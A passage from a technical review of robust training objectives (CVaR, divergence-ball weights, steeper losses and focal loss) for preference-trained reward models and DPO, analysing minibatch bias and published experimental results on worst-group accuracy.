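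Suppose that some of the common pairs, making up 10% of all the data, are hard for both models and have a loss of 1.5. The remaining common pairs have lower losses, so the averages of 0.30 and 0.36 are unchanged. CVaR at 10% is then 1.5 for both models. The bound still holds, but it no longer reflects the loss on the rare kind, which is almost twice as high under A. At a level of 20% the two models differ again, with 1.35 for A and 1.09 for B. That level gives no strict guarantee for a 10% subpopulation, but the objective now responds to the loss on the rare kind. A developer may therefore do better with a level well above the share of the group they want to protect.

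These objectives take the worst case over every subset of the given size, whether or not its members have anything in common. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) calls a high-loss subset contrived when it matches no real group, and gives randomly mislabeled examples as the typical case. Capacity that the model uses to fit such subsets is not available for the rare subpopulation.

The bound also applies to the loss, so it limits ranking errors only indirectly. A misranked pair has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, so the misranked fraction of S is at most the CVaR divided by 0.693. To guarantee 80% accuracy on every subpopulation of 10% or more, the CVaR at 10% would have to be below 0.139. But if the model misranks a tenth or more of all pairs, the worst tenth consists entirely of misranked pairs, the CVaR is at least 0.693, and the bound guarantees nothing about accuracy. This would be true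 of the reward model described earlier, which has 83.2% overall accuracy, on its own test set. Taking the worst case of the error rate directly does not help, for a related reason.

A model that favors neither response can still have a low worst-case loss. In the earlier example, the model cannot tell apart a 90% majority and a 10% minority that want opposite answers. Average-loss training leaves the minority with a loss of 2.303, while CVaR training at 10% gives a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693 for both groups. The minority's loss falls by more than two thirds, but the model now ranks the two responses no better than chance for either group.

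### Worst-group accuracy in experiments

The classic empirical comparison is in *Just Train Twice*. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on four datasets in which a misleading cue predicts the label for most examples. In Waterbirds, for instance, water birds usually appear against water, so a model that relies on the background fails on the few photographed on land. The worst-served group is about 1% of the training data in each dataset. The table gives percent test accuracy on the worst group.

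| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR, no group labels in training | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice, no group labels in training | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Highest group loss, with group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice first trains a model briefly on the average loss, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. Averaged over the datasets, CVaR closed about a fifth of the gap between average-loss and group-labeled training, and Just Train Twice closed about three quarters. On CelebA, CVaR improved accuracy for the worst group but lowered overall accuracy from 95.6% to 82.5%.

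Liu and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, the worst group made up 1% to 10% of CVaR's high-loss set during training, compared with 19% of the fixed set that Just Train Twice uses. At some points CVaR gave weight to as few as a fifth of the group's examples. Recomputing the set seems to be part of the problem, since Just Train Twice's accuracy on the worst group fell to 77.1% when they made it refresh its set every 10 epochs.

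The best CVaR level had little relation to the size of the worst group. It was 0.2 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on MultiNLI, although the worst group made up only about 1% of each dataset. At levels that high, CVaR guarantees almost nothing for a group that small. On CelebA the best level was 0.00852, close to the worst group's share, but Zhai and colleagues got their best result on the same dataset at 0.1 when they divided it into more groups.

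CVaR doesn't use group labels during training, but Liu and colleagues needed them to find a good level. They tuned every method on a small validation set with labeled groups. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, CVaR's accuracy on the worst group dropped from 75.9% to 62.0% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 36.1% on CelebA.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, a later paper, tests plain CVaR on three of the four datasets and gets similarly poor results. It also tests an adversary that sets example weights with a small network applied to the model's features, which makes it hard to single out individual examples. This raised worst-group accuracy from 75.5% to 86.3% on Waterbirds and from 64.7% to 80.9% on CelebA, roughly level with Just Train Twice. Part of CVaR's shortfall therefore seems to come from letting the adversary pick any subset.

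In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets with no group labels in training or validation, choosing models by accuracy on the worst class (label value). Mean worst-group accuracy was 57.8% for CVaR, 59.9% for the average loss and 60.1% for Just Train Twice. Most of CVaR's deficit relative to the average loss came from MultiNLI and a set of clinical notes, and it beat the average loss on Waterbirds, CelebA and a chest X-ray dataset. Minimizing the highest loss over classes reached 64.5%, and some methods that rebalance the classes did better. Those methods have no direct counterpart for preference pairs, because swapping the two responses reverses the label, so there is no rare class to rebalance.

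## Training with worst-case weights, and the results

Computing exact worst-case weights requires the current loss of every training pair. With 400,000 pairs, that takes 400,000 forward passes before each update, so developers estimate the weights instead, either by solving for them within a small random batch or by keeping a running threshold. At the batch sizes common in reward model training, the resulting objective can be far from the exact one.

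### Weights from a single batch

The simplest method treats each batch as if it were the whole dataset. It draws n pairs at random, computes their losses, finds the worst-case weights over those pairs, and updates the model with the weighted gradient. For CVaR at level α, this means training on the αn pairs with the highest losses in each batch.

Levy and colleagues show that this method minimizes the expected worst-case loss over a random batch, which is never higher than the worst-case loss over the full dataset. This follows from the dual form, which is a minimum over a threshold η. Each batch uses its own best threshold instead of the full dataset's, which can only lower the value.

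For example, if the five running pairs are the full dataset, CVaR at α = 0.4 is 1.55. In batches of two drawn with replacement, the cap on each weight, 1/(0.4 × 2), is above 1, so the harder pair gets all the weight. The expected batch CVaR is only 1.16. Averaged over many batches, the five pairs get weights of 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, whereas exact CVaR gives them 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

This gap, the bias of the batch method, shrinks as n grows. If the losses lie between 0 and B, it is at most a constant times

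- B / √(αn) for CVaR,
- B √((1 + ρ) log n / n) for a chi-square ball of radius ρ,
- B² / (λn) for a chi-square penalty λ.

The bounds on the bias can't be improved by more than constant and logarithmic factors when losses can take just two values. Suppose a tenth of the pairs have loss 1 and the rest have loss 0, so CVaR at 10% is 1. The batch version averages 0.65 with batches of 10, 0.88 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. If the losses are spread smoothly, the bias shrinks as 1/n for all of these objectives, where n is the batch size.

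The variance of the gradient estimate falls as 1/n in the batch size n for CVaR and the chi-square penalty. Levy and colleagues construct cases where a larger batch does not reduce the variance for a fixed chi-square radius. This is a reason to prefer the penalty when batches are small.

The experiments trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. One dataset had 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones, and the other was ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. With a chi-square penalty, batches of 50 to 5,000 came within 2% of the best training loss in about the same number of passes over the data. Batches of 10 did so on ImageNet but not on the digits. Using the whole dataset at every step took 9 to 36 times as much computation as the mid-sized batches. An alternative estimator, which removes most of the bias by occasionally drawing a much larger batch, converged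 more slowly because its gradients were noisier.

On the digits, the robust objectives cut the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% but improved its accuracy only slightly. Most reward model benchmarks report accuracy, so they may not show this kind of gain.

### What a batch of 16 does to the objective

Reward models are large, so a single device often holds only 8 or 16 pairs at a time. A weight can't exceed 1, so a pair in a batch of n never gets more than n times its ordinary weight. For CVaR at any level of 1/n or less, the hardest pair in the batch gets all the weight. With 16 pairs, all levels of 6.25% or less produce the same training run, so lowering the level from 5% to 1% to protect a smaller group has no effect.

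Training on the batch maximum spreads weight over many pairs, because the hardest pair differs from batch to batch. A pair whose loss is higher than a fraction u of all losses gets on average n u^(n-1) times its ordinary weight, since it gets weight only when the other n - 1 pairs in its batch are easier. For n = 16, the factor is 16 for the hardest pair in the dataset, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and 0.0005 at the median. Batches of 16 put 15% of the weight on the hardest 1% of pairs and 81% on the hardest 10%, while exact CVaR at 1% puts all the weight on the hardest 1%.

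Small batches also often contain no pair from a rare group, and no choice of weights can help a group that is absent. A group that makes up 1% of the pairs is absent from 85% of random batches of 16, and a group that makes up 10% is absent from 19%.

The total variation objective changes most when computed on batches. At a radius of 0.2, the hardest pair gets about 4 times its ordinary weight in a batch of 16, compared with 20,000 times in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. The adversary moves all the weight from the three easiest pairs and a fifth of the weight from the fourth to the hardest pair, raising its weight from 0.06 to 0.26. A single misclick can therefore do far less damage than in the exact objective. At a radius of 15/16 or more, the objective is the largest loss in the batch.

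Accumulating gradients over several batches before an update does not increase n, because the weights still sum to one within each batch. To get a larger n, a developer can compute the losses for a large pool of pairs without gradients, solve for the weights over the pool, and then backpropagate only through the pairs that received weight. This requires an extra forward pass for the pairs in the pool.

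### Running thresholds and stored losses

With the CVaR dual, a developer can train the threshold η along with the model instead of solving for weights. After each batch, η rises if more than a fraction α of the losses were above it and falls if fewer were. In the running example's batch, with α = 0.4, four of the five losses exceed η = 0.2, so η rises. At η = 0.6, exactly two losses exceed it, so η stays the same.

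Because the dual is an ordinary average over pairs, its minibatch gradient is unbiased at any batch size, but it is noisy. With α = 0.01 and n = 16, 85% of batches contain no pair above the correct threshold and leave the model unchanged. When a batch contains one such pair, that pair gets 100 times its ordinary weight. Levy and colleagues compare worst-case bounds in which the number of gradient computations grows as 1/α² for the running threshold and as 1/α for their own estimators. A fixed chi-square radius needs a second running parameter, and Levy and colleagues cite earlier work in which that version failed to converge.

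In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020) store the most recent loss of each training example and sample batches with probabilities given by the exponential weights over the stored losses, so hard examples appear in more batches instead of getting more weight within a batch. An optional correction for outdated stored losses multiplies each example's gradient by exp((current loss - stored loss)/λ), within fixed limits. On brain tumor segmentation, the method narrowed the interquartile range of the scores for two tumor regions by 2%. Preference training often lasts only one or two epochs, so a stored loss could be a whole epoch old, and many pairs would not have one yet during the first epoch.

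### A reward model with total variation weights

Mandal and colleagues use the batch method to train reward models. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set the initial parameters of the reward model.
2. Draw a batch of n preference pairs at random.
3. Compute each pair's Bradley-Terry loss under the current model, and find the worst-case weights within a radius ρ of equal weights.
4. Multiply each pair's gradient by its weight and add up the results.
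5. Take a gradient step. If the new parameters fall outside the permitted set, move them to the nearest permitted point.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for T rounds. Return the average of the parameters over all rounds if the reward is linear in its parameters, and otherwise the best model found along the way.

For step 3 they call a general-purpose convex solver, although for total variation it is enough to sort the losses.

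The stated guarantee for linear reward models is that, with large enough batches, the method comes within ε of the best total variation objective after on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The argument relies on the bias shrinking as √(log n / n), which can't be true for every set of losses. Suppose one pair in a million has loss 1 and all the others have loss 0. At a radius of 0.2, the worst case over the dataset is 0.2. A batch of 1,000 pairs has about a 0.1% chance of containing the hard pair, so the expected batch value is about 0.0002, almost 0.2 too low. It is safer to read the guarantee as applying to the batch objective, which is much milder than the worst case over the dataset.

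The main experiment fine-tuned Gemma-2B-it, a small open model from Google, on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a pool of public preference datasets. Training took two epochs with 16 pairs per GPU on an eight-GPU machine. The worst-case weights are computed over n = 16 pairs if each GPU solves for its own, and n = 128 if the GPUs pool their losses. At a radius of 0.2, the hardest pair would get about 4 times its ordinary weight with 16 pairs and 27 times with 128.

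The table gives percent accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons in which one response is known to be better. Random guessing would score 50%. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the last two columns include standard errors.

| Training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
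| Radius 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| Radius 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| Radius 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| Radius 0.8 | 75.4 | 37.3 | 56.5 | 47.4 ± 7.7 | 54.1 ± 5.3 |
| Radius 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The best radius improves the average by 0.6 points, which is about one standard error of the difference. That radius was picked from six using the same benchmark, which favors the robust method. Reasoning rises by 4.6 points, or about two standard errors. Chat-Hard falls by 2.5 points, which is statistically the clearest change at that radius because its standard errors are small (0.4 and 0.6). In most Chat-Hard comparisons, the worse response looks attractive on the surface.

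At a radius of 0.8, the exact total variation objective would protect a 20% subpopulation, but the trained model does little better than guessing. The researchers did not tune hyperparameters for the reward models, so every radius used the same learning rate. With a larger radius, each update uses fewer pairs and is noisier, so a lower learning rate might have prevented some of the collapse.

### Where the Reasoning gain comes from

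The Reasoning category has seven subsets. One, math-prm, compares correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The other six compare correct and buggy code in different programming languages. The benchmark gives math-prm half of the category's weight, so it makes up an eighth of the overall average.

Mandal and colleagues break down the results of a separate run with a radius of 0.2. Accuracy on math-prm rose from 47.7% to 61.7%, while mean accuracy on code rose from 82.8% to 83.9%. The math-prm gain alone adds 1.75 points to the overall average, more than the run's total improvement from 71.7 to 73.3.

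Accuracy on math-prm also varies a lot without robust training. When the researchers left out Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the standard model scored about 57% on math-prm instead of 47.7%. Pan and colleagues found that the tool Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in those comparisons. Leaving them out also raised the standard model's overall average from 71.7 to 73.6 in one run and 73.0 in another. Removing this doubtful data improved the average more than the robust loss had, and the two runs of the same standard recipe differed by as much as the robust loss gained.

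At large radii, the separate run has higher averages than the five-run averages in the main table, with 74.6 against 61.0 at a radius of 0.4 and 73.4 against 46.4 at 1.0. The standard errors at large radii imply that individual runs differed by tens of points, so training may work in some runs and collapse in others. But the separate run did well at all four radii from 0.4 up, which a difference in setup could also explain.

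### Chi-square weights and a larger model

The appendix has single-run results for other settings, including chi-square models trained on data without the Anthropic comparisons. Their RewardBench average rose from 73.0 to 74.5 at a radius of 0.2, about the same gain as total variation weights gave at that radius in a separate run, but it fell to 67.5 at 0.3 and 56.5 at 0.4. At 0.4, accuracy on code was about 22%, so the model usually ranked the buggy program above the correct one. A chi-square radius of 0.3 protects only subpopulations that make up at least 62.5% of the data, so accuracy fell before the radius was large enough to guarantee anything for a minority.

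Total variation weights on the same data gave average scores of 73.8 at a radius of 0.1 and 73.7 at 0.2, against 73.6 for the average loss. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a larger base model, scored 79.3 with the average loss, 77.6 at a radius of 0.1, 78.8 at 0.2 and 69.1 at 0.4. Its Chat-Hard accuracy fell from 61.4% to 56.1% at a radius of 0.2.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends robust training to ranked lists of responses. With clean labels and lists of four, Qwen3-0.6B trained with the robust loss scored 62.6 on RewardBench, compared with 61.1 for a Bradley-Terry baseline. Reasoning again accounted for most of the gain, rising from 68.6 to 72.7. The comparison changes both the loss and its robustness, so it does not show which one helped. The experiment was meant only to check that moderate robustness does no harm on clean data.

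### DPO with total variation weights

Mandal and colleagues got more consistent gains with DPO. They trained for one epoch on the 400,000 pairs, with 8 pairs per device, and tested on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, HHH Alignment (comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT Bench (judgments of chatbot answers). The table gives percent accuracy.

| Training | Gemma: Unified-Feedback | Gemma: HHH | Gemma: MT Bench | Mistral: Unified-Feedback | Mistral: HHH | Mistral: MT Bench |
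|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| Radius 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 78.7 | 69.4 |
| Radius 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| Radius 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| Radius 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

Several of these gains are well outside the error bars. For example, a radius of 0.4 adds 3.3 points for Gemma on MT Bench, with a standard error of 0.9. A radius of 1.0, which trains on only the hardest pair in each batch, lowers performance on HHH but does not cause the collapse that occurred in the reward models.

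It is less clear that robustness explains the improvement. A worst-case objective normally gives up some average performance to do better on the hardest cases, but here accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source also rises. Standard DPO had probably not finished fitting the data, since it ranked only 60.9% of these pairs correctly, while a reward model built from the same Gemma model ranked 76.5% correctly. Hard pairs have larger gradient factors, so putting more weight on them also makes the updates larger. A standard run with a higher learning rate or a second epoch would distinguish the effect of robustness from that of faster fitting.

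When Gemma was trained with DPO on a smaller set of 20,000 pairs, its RewardBench average rose from 50.3 to 57.0 at a radius of 1.0. About 4.9 of those 6.7 points came from math-prm, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 52.1%, which is roughly what guessing would give. The researchers also used worst-case weights in PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy on reward scores. Gemma's three test accuracies all stayed within two points of standard PPO at every radius.

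### Kullback-Leibler DPO

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) apply exponential weights to DPO in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, KLDPO, computes each pair's DPO loss, weights pair i in proportion to exp((loss_i - mean loss)/τ), where τ is the temperature, and takes a gradient step on the weighted sum. Subtracting the mean loss scales all the weights equally, so it has no effect after normalization.

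The code has to hold the weights constant during the gradient step. Differentiating through them multiplies pair i's gradient contribution by 1 + (loss_i - weighted mean loss)/τ. At τ = 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.05 below the weighted mean would get a factor of -9, so the update would push its loss up.

The temperatures in the experiments run from 0.005 to 0.1, which is very low for this loss. At τ = 0.1, the hardest pair in the running batch gets 99.999% of the weight. At τ = 0.005, a difference of 0.023 between two losses makes one weight 100 times the other. The weights are equal at the start of DPO, but they can't stay equal for long. Near a margin of zero, a margin difference of about 0.046 produces that loss difference. With β = 0.1, this is less than half a unit of log-probability, summed over a whole response. Once the model has moved that far, KLDPO as written trains on little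 more than the hardest pair in each batch. The choice of temperature should then matter little, and the largest model's scores at 0.005 and 0.01 are within 0.03 of each other on every benchmark.

The theory covers policies that are log-linear in known features, with data that cover all the feature directions. Under these conditions, the distance between the learned parameters and the best robust parameters shrinks as n^(-1/4), where n is the number of training pairs, compared with n^(-1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for ordinary DPO. The Kullback-Leibler bound also contains the exponential of the largest loss divided by the smallest permitted temperature. With a loss of 0.693 and a temperature of 0.005, this is about 10^60, so the bound is too large to be useful at the temperatures in the experiments.

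#### Tests under a changed reward

In the first test, a small GPT-2 model learned from preferences generated by a blend of two reward functions, one for text expressing fear and one for anger. The training blend mostly weighted fear, and the evaluation shifted step by step toward anger. DPO did best near the training blend and got much worse as the blend moved away, while KLDPO stayed stable and outperformed DPO under the shift.

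This is a change in the reward. Every training label came from the same blended reward, so no hidden minority of pairs had its own preferences. A second test used a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, trained on pairs of quality scores from the reward model ArmoRM and evaluated on five scores, three of them unseen in training. KLDPO beat DPO on all five.

For the third test, models wrote ten responses to each prompt, ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair. The researchers evaluated the trained models on the benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover instruction following (IFEval), mixed hard tasks (BBH), mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning over long stories (MUSR) and broad knowledge (MMLU). Scores run from 0 to 1.

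| Model and training | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Llama 1B, KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
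| Llama 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Llama 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KLDPO improves most over DPO on instruction following and, for the two larger models, on mathematics. It scores lower than DPO on MUSR for every model, by 0.08 to 0.10 for the largest. The results don't include scores from before preference training, so some of the gains may only mean that KLDPO harmed the models less than DPO did. The 8B model scored 0.03 on MATH after DPO, below the 1B model's 0.08, which suggests that DPO did some harm.

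The labels are also unusually well suited to training on hard pairs. They came from a reward model, and each pair consists of the best and worst of ten responses. Such data contains few misclicks or close calls, so a high loss is much more likely to mean that the model has something to learn. The good results may not carry over to human labels.

### DRO-REBEL and the shrinking radius

In *DRO-REBEL*, Sahu and Wells (2025) put worst-case weights on the loss from REBEL, which fits the policy to the difference in reward between two responses by regression. REBEL therefore uses a squared error instead of DPO's Bradley-Terry loss. They derive versions for Kullback-Leibler, chi-square and Wasserstein balls and report that these did better than DPO and KLDPO on tests that include the emotion and ArmoRM tasks above.

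The main theoretical result concerns the n^(-1/4) rate. The faster n^(-1/2) rate holds, for KLDPO as well, if the Kullback-Leibler or chi-square radius shrinks as 1/n². With a radius that small, the objective stays close to the average loss, and the ball no longer reliably contains the distribution that generated the data. Keeping that distribution inside the ball requires a radius that shrinks only as 1/n, which brings back the n^(-1/4) rate.

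Both schedules set the radius far below what is needed to protect a small subpopulation. With 100,000 pairs, 1/n is 0.00001, and a Kullback-Leibler ball of that radius protects only subpopulations that make up at least 99.999% of the data. Protecting every 10% subpopulation takes a radius of 2.30, regardless of the dataset's size. The trade-off that Sahu and Wells describe concerns sampling error in the training set, and they illustrate it with a simulation that reweights 15 known groups.

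Their chi-square algorithm needs a correction before use. It minimizes η + √(2ρ) × √(mean of (loss_i - η)+²), but under their definition of the divergence, √(2ρ) should be √(1 + ρ). When the radius ρ is below 0.5, the printed expression falls without limit as η decreases, so it has no minimum.

### Hidden subpopulations remain untested

The most direct test would be to train a reward model with CVaR or chi-square weights on preference pairs without group labels, and identify a minority group only at evaluation. A search found no such test. The RewardBench categories are not groups within the training data, and the radii that worked there are too small to protect a minority. *TPO* (2026) covers shifts in group shares along with shifts in prompts and labels, but it computes a separate loss for each group, so it needs a group label for every pair.

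The two benchmarks of Zhao and colleagues, in which 15% of users hold minority preferences, would suit such a test. The batches would have to be much larger than 16 pairs, since a batch of 16 contains only two or three minority pairs on average. Researchers would also have to choose the CVaR level without looking at minority accuracy, because Liu and colleagues found that CVaR lost its advantage on Waterbirds and CelebA when they tuned it for average accuracy. A baseline with a tuned learning rate would show whether the weights merely speed up training.

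## Steeper losses and focal loss

A developer can also emphasize hard pairs without an adversary by weighting all pairs equally and changing the loss on each one. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that a model trained with worst-case weights is also a solution of an ordinary average-loss problem, with a loss whose gradients grow faster on hard pairs.

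### The steeper-loss theorem

Hu and colleagues call one loss steeper than another if its gradient is the original gradient times h(loss), where h is never negative, never decreases as the loss grows, and is not constant. Their theorem starts from a stationary point of a worst-case objective over a divergence ball, meaning parameters at which the gradient is zero. There is then a steeper loss whose plain average has a stationary point at the same parameters. The proof is short:

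1. The gradient of the worst-case objective is the sum of the pairs' gradients, each multiplied by its worst-case weight.
2. The weights never decrease as the loss grows. If an easier pair had more weight than a harder one, swapping the two weights would leave the divergence unchanged and raise the expected loss, so the original weights would not be the worst case.
3. Pairs with equal losses can have equal weights, because averaging their weights leaves the expected loss unchanged and cannot increase the divergence.
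4. The weight is therefore a function h of the loss. At these parameters, the loss with gradient h(loss) times the original has the same average gradient as the worst-case objective, which is zero.

The argument applies to neural networks as well as simpler models. If the scores are linear in the parameters and the original loss is convex, the shared point is the global minimum of both problems.

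The theorem does not give a developer the steeper loss in advance, because the function h comes from the weights at the solution and so depends on the data, the radius and the model. Training on the steeper loss from the start would also follow a different path from robust training, since the worst-case weights change as the losses do.

### Steeper versions of the Bradley-Terry loss

The weight rules for CVaR, chi-square and Kullback-Leibler each correspond to a steeper loss on pairs. The last column gives the size of the gradient with respect to the margin m when m is very negative.

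| Objective | Loss on a pair, up to a constant factor | Gradient size for a badly misranked pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average | log(1 + exp(-m)) | 1 |
| CVaR | (loss - η)+ | 1 |
| Chi-square | (loss - η)+² / 2 | about -m - η |
| Kullback-Leibler | λ (1 + exp(-m))^(1/λ) | about exp(-m/λ) |

Under CVaR, a pair has no gradient once its loss falls below η, which happens when its margin exceeds -log(exp(η) - 1). For η = 0.6 this cutoff is a margin of 0.2. Below the cutoff, the gradient is the Bradley-Terry gradient times 1/α. (Margin losses change the cutoff more directly, by requiring a minimum margin.)

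The chi-square loss also has a cutoff, at a margin of 0.71 for η = 0.4, but it squares the excess over η. Its gradient therefore keeps growing as the margin falls, whereas the Bradley-Terry gradient levels off at 1.

For Kullback-Leibler with a fixed temperature, the connection is stronger than the theorem requires. The penalized objective is λ times the logarithm of the mean of exp(loss/λ). Since the logarithm is an increasing function, minimizing this is the same as minimizing the mean of exp(loss/λ). At λ = 1,

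exp(log(1 + exp(-m))) = 1 + exp(-m).

The constant 1 does not affect training, so the objective is equivalent to the average of exp(-m), the exponential loss. AdaBoost minimizes this loss by adding simple classifiers one at a time and giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. In the running batch, exp(-m) averages 1.98, and log(1 + 1.98) gives the log-mean-exp of 1.09 found earlier.

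A developer could therefore minimize the λ = 1 objective with ordinary minibatches, without the bias that comes from solving for weights within a batch. But the minibatch gradients would be noisy, because a pair with margin -6 has about 8,000 times the gradient of a pair with margin 3. At the temperature of 0.005 that Xu and colleagues used for KLDPO, the loss on a pair with margin -2 would be about 10^185 before scaling by λ, which is too large to average directly.

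A steeper loss can also stop correcting errors. Hu and colleagues show that making a loss like Bradley-Terry steeper keeps it convex. A model with enough capacity still learns to rank each pair as most annotators would, provided that h is positive at margin zero, where the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.693. Exponential weights always meet this condition. CVaR fails it when η is above 0.693, which happens when the model misranks more than a fraction α of the pairs. With α at 10%, a model that misranks 17% of its training pairs gets no gradient from the 7% that it misranks least badly.

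### Focal loss

Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for detecting objects in images, where easy background regions vastly outnumber the objects. For a preference pair, let p = sigmoid(m) be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The loss is

focal loss = -(1 - p)^γ log p,

where γ ≥ 0 controls how strongly it discounts easy pairs. At γ = 0 it is the Bradley-Terry loss. *FocalPO* (2025) uses p^γ instead of (1 - p)^γ, which favors the easy pairs.

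The extra factor (1 - p)^γ is not the factor by which the gradient changes, because it depends on the margin too. Since dp/dm = p(1 - p), differentiating the product gives

d focal loss / dm = -(1 - p)^(γ+1) + γ p (1 - p)^γ log p.

Taking out the Bradley-Terry gradient, -(1 - p), leaves the factor

F(p) = (1 - p)^γ × [1 + γ p (-log p) / (1 - p)].

For γ = 2, F is close to 0 when the model is confident and right. As the margin falls, F rises to 1 at a margin of about -0.86, peaks at 1.22 near p = 0.1, and returns to 1 as p goes to 0. The worst pair therefore has about the same gradient as under the Bradley-Terry loss. Focal loss emphasizes hard pairs mainly by shrinking the gradients of easy ones.

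The table compares it with the exponential loss on the running batch. The two factors multiply the Bradley-Terry gradient, and the last three columns give each pair's share of the summed gradient sizes.

| Margin | Exponential factor, 1 + exp(-m) | Focal factor, γ = 2 | Share, Bradley-Terry | Share, exponential | Share, focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.007 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.093 | 9% | 2% | 1% |
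| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.365 | 18% | 6% | 8% |
| -0.5 | 2.65 | 0.845 | 29% | 17% | 30% |
| -2 | 8.39 | 1.222 | 42% | 75% | 61% |

The difference is larger when the batch contains an extreme pair. Suppose a sixth pair has margin -6, perhaps because an annotator misclicked. That pair accounts for 32% of the summed gradients under the Bradley-Terry loss, 37% under focal loss, 47% under CVaR at α = 0.4 and 98% under the exponential loss.

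Focal loss does not meet the definition of a steeper loss, because F falls again for the hardest pairs. It also can't reproduce the worst case over any divergence ball once a batch has two pairs with different losses and margins below the peak of F (about -2.1 for γ = 2). The harder pair then has the smaller factor, whereas worst-case weights never decrease as the loss increases.

The focal factor of a pair also depends only on its own margin, whereas a worst-case weight depends on the losses of other pairs. The minibatch gradient of focal loss is therefore unbiased at any batch size, which makes it easy to use with small batches. But focal loss has no counterpart to the CVaR guarantee for hidden subpopulations. It also changes the overall size of the updates. At the start of DPO, every pair has p = 0.5 and a factor of 0.60, so focal loss with γ = 2 begins like standard DPO with a learning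 rate 40% lower. Later, when most pairs have large margins, their gradients almost vanish. Comparing focal loss with Bradley-Terry at the same learning rate therefore mixes the effect of the emphasis on hard pairs with the effect of smaller steps.

### What the score means under a changed loss

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, sigmoid(m) estimates how often annotators would choose the preferred response. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that, for every γ > 0, the probability that minimizes focal loss can differ from the true probability.

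The earlier example, where one margin applies to both a 90% majority and a 10% minority who want opposite answers, shows the size of the effect.

| Loss | Best margin | sigmoid(m) | Majority's Bradley-Terry loss | Minority's Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Exponential | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.288 | 1.386 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.365 | 1.185 |
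| CVaR at 10% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Focal loss cuts the minority's loss by about half, but the minority's accuracy does not improve because the majority's answer still ranks first. A developer who reads the scores as probabilities would also underestimate how lopsided the preference is.

### Reward models trained with focal loss

In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained reward models with a focal Bradley-Terry loss on about 40,500 human-labeled pairs from HelpSteer3. They divided the margin by a temperature of 1.2 or 1.3 before computing p and set γ to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the base model. At these settings the focal factor never exceeds about 1.12. They also gave each pair a weight based on the square root of the annotators' preference strength. Batches held 8 pairs, so worst-case weights within a batch would have only crudely approximated the full objective.

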